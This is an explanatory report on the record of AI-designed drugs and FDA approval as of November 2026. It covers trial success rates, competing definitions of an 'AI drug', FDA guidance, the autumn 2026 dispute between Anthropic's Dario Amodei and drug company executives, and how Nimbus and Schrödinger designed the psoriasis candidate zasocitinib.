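# AI-Designed Drugs and FDA Approval: The Record as of November 2026

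## How a drug reaches FDA approval, and what "designed by AI" means

An AI-designed drug is a medicine with a molecule that machine-learning software generated or substantially optimised. Companies have worked on such drugs since the 2010s, and by November 2026 they had taken a number of them into human trials. By the usual count, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has approved none. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* showed no approvals on 18 November 2026. The lack of approvals came up in a public argument that month, when senior drug company executives disputed forecasts that AI would soon cure most diseases. How much it means depends on how long and risky the approval path is for any drug, and on which drugs count as designed by AI.

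### From a target to a candidate

Most drugs work by acting on one molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the target. Researchers start by choosing a target, on the hypothesis that acting on it, such as by blocking an enzyme or switching on a receptor, will change the course of a disease. Support for the hypothesis may come from genetics, studies of diseased tissue or, best of all, another company's drug that already works on the same target.

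Next, chemists need a compound that acts on the target. The traditional method is screening, in which robots test a large collection of compounds and pick out the few that bind. These first hits are rarely fit to be medicines. They bind too weakly, or they also bind other proteins, or the liver destroys them within minutes. So chemists make variants, test them, and use the results to decide what to make next. A change that improves binding often spoils something else, such as how well the gut absorbs the compound, and the loop can run for years. At the end of it the company picks a candidate, the specific compound that it will develop. (Antibodies and other biological products go through a similar loop, except that researchers alter a protein's sequence instead of a small molecule.)

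The company then tests the candidate in animals to look for toxic effects and estimate a safe starting dose for people. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services, repeats an industry figure of four to five years for this early work without AI. Before the first human trial, the company must apply to the FDA. The agency's drug centre received more than 3,000 such applications in 2025, according to *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the FDA's report on that year's approvals, though not all were for new molecules.

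### Three phases of trials, and where drugs fail

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to patients with the disease and look for the first evidence of benefit. Phase 3 is meant to confirm that benefit in large groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers judge the later trials by an endpoint, a measurement they choose in advance, such as lung capacity after a year or the share of patients whose skin has cleared. If Phase 3 goes well, the company files a New Drug Application (NDA), the request for permission to sell a small-molecule drug. Biological products have an equivalent application.

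The table gives each stage's usual size and length and the share of drugs that pass it, which the industry calls the probability of success. The trial sizes and lengths come from the FDA's guide for patients, by way of AIAIAI.FYI. The newer of the two sets of pass rates comes from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which reports 2014 to 2023 data from Citeline, a firm that tracks drug pipelines.

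| Stage | People | Usual length | Pass rate, Citeline | Pass rate, FDA guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 25–30% |
| FDA review | – | 10 to 12 months | 92% | – |

Citeline's four rates multiply to 6.7%, so about one programme in fifteen that enters Phase 1 ends in approval. The FDA's three rates differ considerably from Citeline's on where drugs fail, but they multiply to a similar figure, 6 or 7% before review.

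On Citeline's figures, more drug programmes now fail in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, although people in the industry often say that most failures come in Phase 2. Of 1,000 programmes that start Phase 1, companies stop 530 in Phase 1, about 338 in Phase 2 and 59 in Phase 3. About six more fail at FDA review, which leaves 67. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, but fewer programmes reach it. This pattern is fairly new. In Vivo, a trade magazine that published the same analysis under the same title, put the Phase 1 pass rate at over 75% in 2006–2008 and below 40% in the latest period. It attributes the drop to companies increasingly enrolling patients in Phase 1 and looking for early signs that the drug works, so that they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials.

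Phase 2 is the first stage at which researchers properly assess whether a drug works, as *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, an older review of published estimates, points out, and this is why the odds there are poor. Laboratory tests can show that a molecule binds its target, and Phase 1 can show that people tolerate it, but neither shows that the target matters in the human disease. Animal experiments are supposed to help with that, but a mouse with an artificially scarred lung is a rough stand-in for a patient whose lungs have been scarring for years. Researchers use the term predictive validity for how well a laboratory measurement or model predicts what happens in patients, and for many diseases it is low. Even a well-designed molecule will fail in Phase 2 if it acts on the wrong target. Companies also end trials for commercial reasons, such as tidying up a portfolio. The same review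 found that such reasons may account for as many as a third of the trials that companies ended in Phases 1 and 2 between 2005 and 2010.

The 6.7% figure is an average, and the rate varies widely by disease. In Vivo gives 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Citeline counted 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, so a drug that a company tries in three diseases appears three times. Estimates also vary by method. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used 406,038 trial records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. They warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, which risked selection bias, and several of their results differed from the industry's.

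The Citeline data end in 2023, but the picture has probably not moved much since. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, wrote that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before. (IQVIA is a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, and the institute is its research arm.)

### Years, money and the FDA's decision

Real programmes take longer than the lengths in the table, which add up to less than eight years for the trials and the review even at their longest. IQVIA (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. The 2024 figure was 8.9 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by the head of IQVIA's clinical operations. Much of the extra time is spent waiting. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025,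 up from 14.9, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the idle time between trials had grown by three months. The usual estimate for the whole process, including early laboratory work, is 10 to 15 years. A molecule that software generated in 2020 would therefore not normally reach pharmacies before 2030.

The cost of developing a drug is less certain than the time it takes. The best-known estimate, from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, is about $2.6 billion per approved drug, including the cost of failures. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects that figure, pointing to non-profit developers that have produced medicines for as little as $50 million, or up to $186 million with failures included. IntuitionLabs, which reports both sides, also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the clinical phase accounts for roughly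 80% of the cost. Reliable figures for each phase are scarce, but larger trials cost more, and In Vivo describes Phase 3 failures as the most expensive. If McKinsey's share is about right, a tool that made discovery free would cut the total cost by only about a fifth, unless it also led to fewer failures later.

Most of the risk of failure is over by the time an application reaches the FDA. Reviewers use the trial data to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and they check whether the company can make the product reliably. This normally takes 10 to 12 months. The target is about four months shorter for a priority review, which the FDA reserves for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs (those with active ingredients new to the US market), compared with a ten-year average of about 47. It approved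 39 of them on the first attempt. It also sent 19 letters of refusal, covering 18 novel drugs. Companies can respond to such a letter with more evidence and apply again.

### Where AI can enter

Developers use AI at nearly every point on this path, and the methods have little in common beyond the name.

Software helps researchers choose a drug's target by searching genetic data, tissue measurements and published papers and ranking the proteins that seem to drive a disease. PandaOmics, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, does this. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which lets chemists see where a drug might fit. Other models, trained on past test results, score huge numbers of compounds so that the laboratory tests only the most promising. Models trained on known chemistry can also propose new molecules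 to match a list of desired properties; Insilico's tool for this is Chemistry42. Image software compares photographs of diseased and healthy cells and looks for compounds that make the diseased cells look more like healthy ones, an approach on which the American company Recursion built its business. In clinical trials, software helps find suitable patients, speeds up the opening of trial sites and processes the data.

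Physics-based simulation is harder to classify. It uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule binds its target. It does not learn from data, so strictly speaking, it is not machine learning. But design teams often combine it with a learned model, using the model to filter molecules quickly and the simulation for slower, accurate checks, and press reports rarely distinguish the two.

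Most of the AI work so far has been in designing molecules. In a set of clinical programmes at smaller companies where the IQVIA Institute could verify the use of AI, the largest share used it to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, a handful did both, and a few more used it to choose which disease or patients the drug should treat.

The mix matters because better molecule design doesn't address the main reason drugs fail in Phase 2. It can produce a compound that the body absorbs well and tolerates, which should help in Phase 1, but it can't make a doubtful target a good one. Only AI that picks better targets, or better matches drugs to patients, addresses that larger problem, and fewer companies have taken this approach into clinical trials. The early trial statistics fit this, although they rest on small numbers. AI programmes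 have shown an advantage in Phase 1 but none so far in Phase 2.

### Three definitions and their counts

"AI drug" may mean different things because AI can do one or several of these jobs. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for using the label. Most uses fit one of three definitions.

AI-designed drugs are the narrowest category, in which software generated or substantially optimised the molecule. AI-discovered drugs also include those for which AI chose the target or picked out an existing compound, even if chemists did the rest conventionally. AI-repurposed drugs are existing medicines for which AI suggested a new use.

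| Definition | What AI did | FDA approvals by November 2026 | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed | Generated or substantially optimised the molecule | 0 | Closest: zasocitinib (under FDA review, label disputed) and rentosertib (Phase 3) |
| AI-discovered | Any of the above, or chose the target, or picked out an existing compound | 0 among new molecules; at least 2 if repurposed drugs count | The same two are closest |
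| AI-repurposed | Suggested a new use for an existing drug | At least 2 | Baricitinib (for COVID-19) and Igalmi (for agitation) |

The count is zero or two, depending on how the second row is read. The phrase "picked out an existing compound", taken literally, describes repurposing, so the second row would also include the two approvals in the last row. The trackers that report zero approvals of "AI-discovered" drugs are evidently counting only new molecules.

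Some reports use even stricter wording. IntuitionLabs cites an industry tracker for the claim that no "fully AI-designed" drug has FDA approval. The claim is true, but we can learn little about AI from it. It would probably remain true for a very long time, because people still decide which experiments to run, make the compounds and choose which one to take forward.

Sources also disagree about how much of a drug's design must involve AI to meet the word "substantially." Medicinal chemists have used statistical models to predict the properties of compounds for decades, and nobody called the results AI drugs. Sources draw the line at different points between that routine use and a molecule produced by a generative model. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers combined physics-based simulation with machine learning, is a borderline case. The FDA's decision is due in the first quarter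 of 2027. If the agency approves the pill, some trackers will count it as the first approved AI-designed drug, and others will have grounds not to.

### Why the FDA keeps no count of its own

The FDA cannot settle which drugs count as "designed by AI", because it does not sort drugs by how their makers found them. Its report on the 2025 approvals lists each drug by trade name and active ingredient, then groups them by features such as whether they have a new mechanism of action, treat a rare disease, went through a faster review programme, or reached the United States before any other country. There is no group for AI, and the law does not require one. In August 2026 the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi wrote in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that approval "is not a prize for ingenuity".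 A company has to show that its product is safe and that it works.

"No AI-designed drug approved" is therefore a count that journalists, analysts and trackers compile from what companies disclose, and it can be too high or too low. A company that wants investors has reason to play up AI's part in its drug, while a large manufacturer whose chemists used machine learning for one step may never mention it. Such software may have helped develop some of the 46 drugs from 2025 without any public record of its use. But a company is unlikely to keep quiet about winning approval for a new molecule that it can plausibly present as the work of AI, so the count does establish that none has yet done so.

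The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from its drug centre, mentions more than 500 submissions "with AI components" between 2016 and 2023. These are filings in which a company used AI somewhere in the studies or the manufacturing. The drugs themselves may have been designed without AI, so the figure is not a count of AI-designed drugs.

In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its examples include models that reduce the number of animal studies, models that predict how the body will process a drug, and software that turns large sets of patient data into trial endpoints. The draft covers laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs after they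 go on sale. It excludes AI used for internal efficiency, such as help with writing an application, and AI used in drug discovery, although the FDA acknowledges in a footnote that discovery would generally count as part of a drug's life cycle.

For the uses it covers, the draft proposes a seven-step check. The company states the question the model will answer, defines the model's exact role, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for the job. The FDA defines a model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of its hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Both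 factors are high, so the risk is high, and the FDA may ask for full details of the model and its data. In the other example, software checks the fill level of vials in a factory. A mistake could still be serious, but workers also measure a sample from every batch by hand, so the risk is medium.

Nothing in this process requires a company to explain how it found its molecule, so an AI-designed drug faces the same tests as any other and gets no credit for its origin. This makes sense on the agency's own terms, because the animal tests and the three phases of trials are meant to expose a useless molecule whether a model or a chemist proposed it. By contrast, if a model wrongly classifies a patient as safe to send home, the error may hurt someone before anyone notices.

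The draft is not binding. Drug Discovery News, a trade magazine, listed it as awaiting finalisation in mid-2026, and no final version has come to light since. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency added ten guiding principles for the use of AI in drug development. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in July that the FDA's drug centre (CDER) intends to publish guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and in clinical studies. The timing is unclear. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported the same month that Marty Makary, the commissioner who had pushed hardest for AI at the agency, had left, as had its chief AI officer. In November the agency still described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority on its web hub (FDA, 2026), where it used the term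 "Super Intelligence", the official name for all AI across federal agencies after an executive order in September.

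## What drug company executives and AI company leaders said in autumn 2026

The argument began with a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had been making versions of it for two years. In autumn 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, he made it firmer, and senior people at several large drug companies disputed it in the press.

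### Amodei's forecast and its conditions

Amodei hedged the original version heavily. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he sketched what the world might look like if everything went right with powerful AI, and he called the details guesses. EconoTimes pointed out in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) that the timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first. Amodei also set different goals for different diseases.

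Amodei also addressed the objection that clinical trials take years. In the essay, he argued that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, since it takes many patients and a long time to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect would take less time to test, and regulators would approve it faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. So Amodei expects faster trials mainly because AI would produce better drugs. The statistical argument is reasonable, but a large effect helps less when a disease develops slowly. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for people in the comparison group to fall ill.

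In a later interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei spoke of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI working with leading scientists could make medical progress ten times as fast and fit a century of advances into five to ten years. He said the results might include treatments for most cancers and a doubled human lifespan, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026).

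In August 2026 Amodei was more self-critical. He wrote on social media that the best way for AI companies to win over people who distrust AI would be to actually cure cancer. He said that merely claiming AI would do it had become a cliché, and that most people thought it deceptive. 박 (2026) reported his comments from South Korea in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*.

On September 23, Amodei said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, which Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, described as a possible new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei said that curing most diseases in five to ten years sounds hard to achieve but is possible if AI is used at every stage of biomedical research and development. *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (新浪网, 2026), a short Chinese report, gives the reasons. Faster basic biology should turn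 up new drug targets and kinds of treatment, and AI should also speed up the experiments that check them and the development that follows.

Anthropic then made the same case to investors. In a letter first published with its share-offering documents, the company's seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". Their examples of what Claude was already doing for drug companies were more modest, such as cutting the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". On 10 November, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for prospective shareholders, in which Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported on both the letter and the video, and is the source of these quotations.

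This was a stronger claim than the one in September. Amodei was now saying what would happen rather than what could, and he measured the time from the present instead of from the arrival of powerful AI. Making a disease a relic also takes longer than finding a cure, because doctors must treat nearly everyone who has it. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei returned to the older wording in a speech and said that AI working with people could compress a century of medical progress into a decade.

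Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the Indian Institute of Science that AI might cut drug development from about ten years to months or even weeks. He added that predicting protein shapes, DeepMind's best-known success, is only one part of the work, Ramesh reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that AI would make significant progress in treating diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

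### The drug companies' replies

Some drug company executives had voiced doubts before the autumn. In March David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, called AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). But the replies that drew wide attention came in a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese news sites were summarising by 5 November, five days before Anthropic's video.

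The bluntest reply came from Jeffrey Leiden, executive chairman and former chief executive of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which is known for its cystic fibrosis drugs. "That's complete BS," he told the Journal. The dates show that Leiden could not have been answering Amodei's words from the video, though several later articles, including Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, set the two together as if he had been. Reporters also disagree about which claim Leiden had in mind. Ramesh wrote that it was the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, named Amodei's September statement instead. Amodei had said "most diseases" and five to ten years, so if Ramesh is right, Leiden was rejecting a somewhat different forecast.

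Two other executives in the Journal's report were milder. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that disease and biology are complex and that it may be premature to say AI will cure cancer. Regeneron's president and chief scientific officer, George Yancopoulos, said that AI would not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, or turn 15 years into five. 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026) reports both remarks in Chinese.

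After the video, Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said that using such a promise to sell shares reeked "of desperation".

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, gave the most detailed reply to the forecast of cures for cancer and Alzheimer's within five to ten years. He rejected it in a Financial Times interview, which *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* (קאהאן, 2026) summarised on the Israeli site ynet on 24 November. In his view, the technology industry approaches medicine as an engineering problem, but people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. They understand far more about how language and computer code work, which is why AI models can learn those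 subjects and predict results in them so much better.

Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer and president of research and development, made a similar point in an MIT Technology Review article of 4 December. Boshoff said Pfizer uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. But the gains are gradual, according to Boshoff, who said "This isn't solved in a day by AI" in remarks that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reproduced.

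The executives did see uses for AI, and several gave figures for what they expect from it. The table lists these figures alongside the AI leaders' forecasts and a goal that Chris Boerner, the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, described to MedCity News.

| Who | What would change | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Time for a century's worth of medical progress | 100 years | 10 years |
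| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Time to develop a drug | About 10 years | Months or weeks |
| Yancopoulos, Regeneron | Time to develop a drug | 15 years | Not as little as 5 |
| Narasimhan, Novartis | Average time to develop a drug | 12 years | 8 years, within a decade |
| Narasimhan, Novartis | Success rate of drugs entering human trials | 8% | 12% |
| Boerner, Bristol Myers Squibb | Length of development cycles | Current length | 30% shorter |
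| Boshoff, Pfizer | Number of promising drugs successfully tested in late-stage trials | Current number | Double |

Narasimhan's figures would be a large improvement by the industry's standards. Companies would get 50% more approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, and four years sooner, though 88 of every 100 drugs that entered trials would still fail. Novartis says it can already cut up to two years from the early laboratory work, which takes four years on average, so at least half of the expected saving would have to come from later stages. Narasimhan expects the industry to reach the eight-year average in about 2036, by which time Amodei expects the four diseases to be gone.

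### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides think the main difficulty is understanding disease. Leiden (2026) made the point at length in *Vertex's executive chairman*, an article about research strategy published on 22 November. When Leiden joined Vertex in 2009, the company had spent two decades on 20 programmes and produced one breakthrough product, which a competitor's better drug soon made obsolete. Leiden wrote that its scientists had usually made a drug that hit its target, but they had "chosen the wrong target in the first place". Vertex therefore restricted itself to diseases for which genetics or an existing drug had already confirmed a target. The article's headline gives the company's trial success rate as above 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry. That industry figure is well above Citeline's 6.7% for the whole path from Phase 1 to approval, so the headline's two percentages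 probably don't measure what the usual statistics do.

Amodei's September argument also started from targets. He and Narasimhan disagree about whether AI can find good targets soon, when so much of the biology is unknown. Amodei expects AI to speed up the basic research that would fill those gaps. Narasimhan's 5% figure, which can only be a rough impression, implies that models now have too little to learn from.

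Fidji Simo, a co-founder of the health data company ChronicleBio, took a position between them. Simo said that in many areas, a lack of the right biological data is a larger obstacle than regulation, though regulation gets more attention. Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* adds that Simo was optimistic about cancer, where decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, tissue images and patient outcomes, but less optimistic about complex chronic diseases. If Simo is right, a single date for "most diseases" makes little sense. This view also suits ChronicleBio's business, since the company builds the kind of data collection Simo says is missing.

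One of Anthropic's own results shows how far basic biology can be from a treatment. On 5 November, Beijing time, the company announced that researchers working with Claude had determined the three-dimensional structure of vaults built in prokaryotic cells (simple cells such as bacteria). Vaults are large hollow protein particles that also occur in human cells. Claude helped the team cut one purification step from about three days to 90 minutes, the kind of acceleration Amodei has in mind. But scientists have known about vaults since 1986 and still have not confirmed what they do, so for now the structure does not give drug designers a target.

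### Who said that no AI-designed drug had been approved

As far as the published accounts show, none of these executives did. In 金融界's article, the sentence directly follows a quotation from Leiden but is outside the quotation marks, and the writer states it as fact. It is also narrower than the usual version because it covers only drugs designed "fully" by AI.

The article is weak evidence of the Journal's wording because the site labels it as AI-generated from third-party data. The word "fully" may be the Journal's or a later addition. Two other accounts of the same report, by Ramesh and 东方财富网, omit the sentence. The only confirmed facts are that the statement circulated with the dispute, as a reporter's words or a machine's summary of them, and that no named drug executive is on record as its source.

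Journalists had made the same observation earlier. In August, Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* said more carefully that no AI-discovered drug had reached the market, "at least not one that's been labelled as such". The trackers also support the statement for new molecules, so it does not depend on Leiden's authority. Leiden's own evidence against AI was a test at Vertex.

### The Vertex test

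Leiden told the Journal that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on a set of 10,000 of its drug compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. Leiden said that AI "on its own" does not work and that, in Vertex's experience, most companies that claim otherwise are not telling the truth.

This test is more serious than most in the field because Vertex used its own data, which the AI companies could not have picked to make their software look good, and because 50 attempts is a large number. If the AI companies had promised that they could turn such data into drugs without much help from chemists, the result is strong evidence against that claim.

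Wider conclusions are hard to draw because none of the accounts describes the test's design. The accounts also differ on the task. According to Ramesh, Vertex used a database of compounds to evaluate the companies, while according to the Chinese reports, the companies analysed the compounds for Vertex. The companies may have had to find a drug among the 10,000 compounds, in which case there may have been none to find, or they may have used the set as training data to design something new. The result would mean much more if Vertex's chemists had found a drug in the same data that the software missed, but Leiden did not mention any comparison with people. The date of the test is also unclear, and AI has changed so quickly that a result from 2020 would be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

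"Working drug" could also mean several things. If Leiden meant an approved medicine, zero out of 50 is the expected result after two or three years. Even if all 50 companies had gotten a candidate into Phase 1, only about three of those candidates would eventually win approval at Citeline's average rate, typically after a decade of trials. If Leiden meant only a compound good enough to enter human trials, zero out of 50 is a poor result, provided the companies had roughly the four to five years that such work usually takes without AI.

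The test also doesn't fit Leiden's own account of why drugs fail. A set of compounds tests whether software can find or improve a molecule. By Leiden's account, Vertex's scientists could already do that, and the costly mistakes were in choosing targets. The test therefore has little bearing on Amodei's main argument that AI will reveal new targets.

### What the companies were doing meanwhile

The drug companies were investing a good deal in AI while their executives played down what it could do. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi had each formed partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Pfizer had built its own generative model, FLOWR. In January 2026, two months before Ricks's remark about AI's weakness in biology and chemistry, Eli Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia announced they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics. Bristol Myers Squibb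 screens all of its small-molecule candidates with AI before laboratory testing. Boerner said the company was well on the way to beating its 30% goal, but he also warned the industry against promises such as "curing cancer in our lifetime".

The AI companies, meanwhile, were moving into drug development. Anthropic bought a biotech start-up that had been working in secret, then a one-person biotech firm that ran almost entirely on AI. It opened a laboratory in San Francisco to study how AI can support basic biology. By May, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), it aimed to shorten life sciences research and development by a factor of ten. On 27 October it said that it had research partnerships with six organisations developing medicines and had begun its own drug programmes, some of them for rare childhood diseases such as forms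 of muscular dystrophy. Most of this work had not reached human testing. OpenAI made its case for AI in medicine in April in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), and in October it announced that it was buying an AI drug-discovery company.

Isomorphic Labs is the best-funded example. It is a sister company of Google DeepMind that Hassabis founded to design drugs with AI, and works with several drugmakers, including Novartis. In November it announced that it had raised $5 billion. That is well over half of the $8.4 billion that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, venture capital and private equity firms invested in all AI drug discovery in 2025, a total about twice that of two years earlier. As of early December, Isomorphic had not started a human trial, so on the ordinary timetable its drugs are unlikely to reach the FDA until the 2030s. MIT Technology Review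 cited the company in arguing more broadly that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company. Besides designing drugs, such a company needs factories, specialists in regulation and a sales force of several thousand people.

Each side's view suited its business. Anthropic was selling shares and had told prospective investors that its work in health and biology would improve public opinion of AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS summarised in *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*. The drug companies' value rests on their experience of getting medicines through trials, which would be worth less if investors believed that software firms could do it faster. As the head of a drug company and a director of Anthropic, Narasimhan had reasons to favour either side. He publicly contradicted Anthropic's chief executive within a week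 of the share sale.

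## Zasocitinib: a psoriasis pill under FDA review

No AI-designed drug has FDA approval yet. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda has submitted to the FDA. It did well in large trials and beat an approved drug of the same type. It is much less clear whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because its designers relied mainly on physics-based simulation and chose a target that was already well supported.

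### Psoriasis and the enzyme TYK2

Plaque psoriasis is an immune disease in which inflammation makes skin cells multiply too quickly and build up into raised, scaly patches that often itch badly. Takeda (2026) estimates that 64 million people worldwide have psoriasis, most of them the plaque form. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, cites a patient group's figure of roughly 125 million. Injected drugs have worked best so far. Many patients would rather take a pill, but pills have generally been less effective.

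TYK2, an enzyme inside cells, relays signals from interleukin-23 (IL-23) and other messenger proteins that drive the inflammation. It was an attractive drug target well before anyone applied AI to it. Studies of human genetics link TYK2 to autoimmune disease, and the review article *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration* notes that mutations disabling the gene may protect against several such diseases. Mice without the enzyme survive and resist a laboratory-induced form of arthritis.

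TYK2 is hard to block on its own because it has three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. These control a wider range of processes in the body, and drugs that block them can cause blood clots and heart problems. All four enzymes work by taking a phosphate group from the molecule ATP and attaching it to another protein. This happens in a pocket in a part of the enzyme called JH1. The pocket is "practically identical" across the family, according to *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, the software company Schrödinger's account of the project. A molecule that fits the pocket in TYK2 will therefore tend to fit the other three.

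A drug can avoid the shared pocket by binding to JH2, a similar-looking region next to JH1. JH2 regulates the part of TYK2 that carries out the reaction, so a drug bound there can keep the enzyme switched off. This is called allosteric inhibition. Scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that such drugs could be highly selective, and their work led to deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), which became the first FDA-approved TYK2 inhibitor in September 2022. The agency did not require the serious safety warnings that JAK inhibitors carry, BioPharma Dive reported, which made the class more attractive to drug companies.

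### How Nimbus and Schrödinger found the molecule

Nimbus Therapeutics, a small company in the Boston area, had been working on TYK2 for about a decade by then. It has never had its own laboratories. In LifeSciVC's *Why Owning the Learning Loop Matters More Than Owning the Lab*, the company says it designs molecules on computers and pays contract firms to make them. In 2016 it teamed up on TYK2 with Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules.

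The project's main tool was Schrödinger's program FEP+, named after a method called free energy perturbation. It predicts how a small change to a molecule will affect how tightly the molecule binds to a protein. The simulation starts with a compound, A, and turns it gradually into a variant, B, using the forces between atoms to calculate how much energy the change costs. The software does this once with the compound in the protein's pocket and once with the compound in water. The difference between the two results is the change in binding energy:

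ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

If the answer is negative, B binds more tightly than A. The calculation has to be accurate because a change of only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes binding ten times stronger or weaker. To predict selectivity, the team ran the same calculation on TYK2's relatives and looked for molecules that bound tightly to TYK2 and weakly to the others.

A machine-learning model would instead learn from compounds that chemists had already tested which features go with tight binding, then look for those features in new compounds. This is very fast, but it becomes unreliable when a new molecule is unlike anything in the training data. FEP+ can handle less familiar molecules because the same physics applies to them, provided researchers have a good three-dimensional structure of the protein. But it is far slower, and the team had to run it on many cloud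 computers. Simulations like FEP+ also rely on experimental data, because their developers tune the formulas for atomic forces to match it. But they tune them for chemistry in general, whereas a machine-learning model of binding usually depends on data about the particular target or similar ones.

Nimbus and Schrödinger first targeted the hard site, JH1. The team used FEP+ to score the potency, selectivity and solubility of 4,000 proposed molecules that had passed quicker checks. Chemists made 46 of them, and nine met the project's criteria in laboratory tests. *Potent and selective TYK2-JH1 inhibitors highly efficacious in rodent model of psoriasis* (2022) describes the resulting series. The candidate from this series was highly selective over JAK2 but only moderately selective over JAK1 and JAK3.

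At about this time, Bristol Myers Squibb published its findings on JH2, and the team switched to that site. The team used FEP+ to design new molecular cores from scratch. Two of these bound well but had problems with properties such as absorption. The team also ran a virtual screen, in which software fitted 2.4 million commercially available compounds into models of the JH2 pocket and ranked them. This gave three distinct types of hit. The team chose one with a pyrazolo-pyrimidine core as the starting point for zasocitinib, partly because the core resembled one that Bristol Myers Squibb had published.

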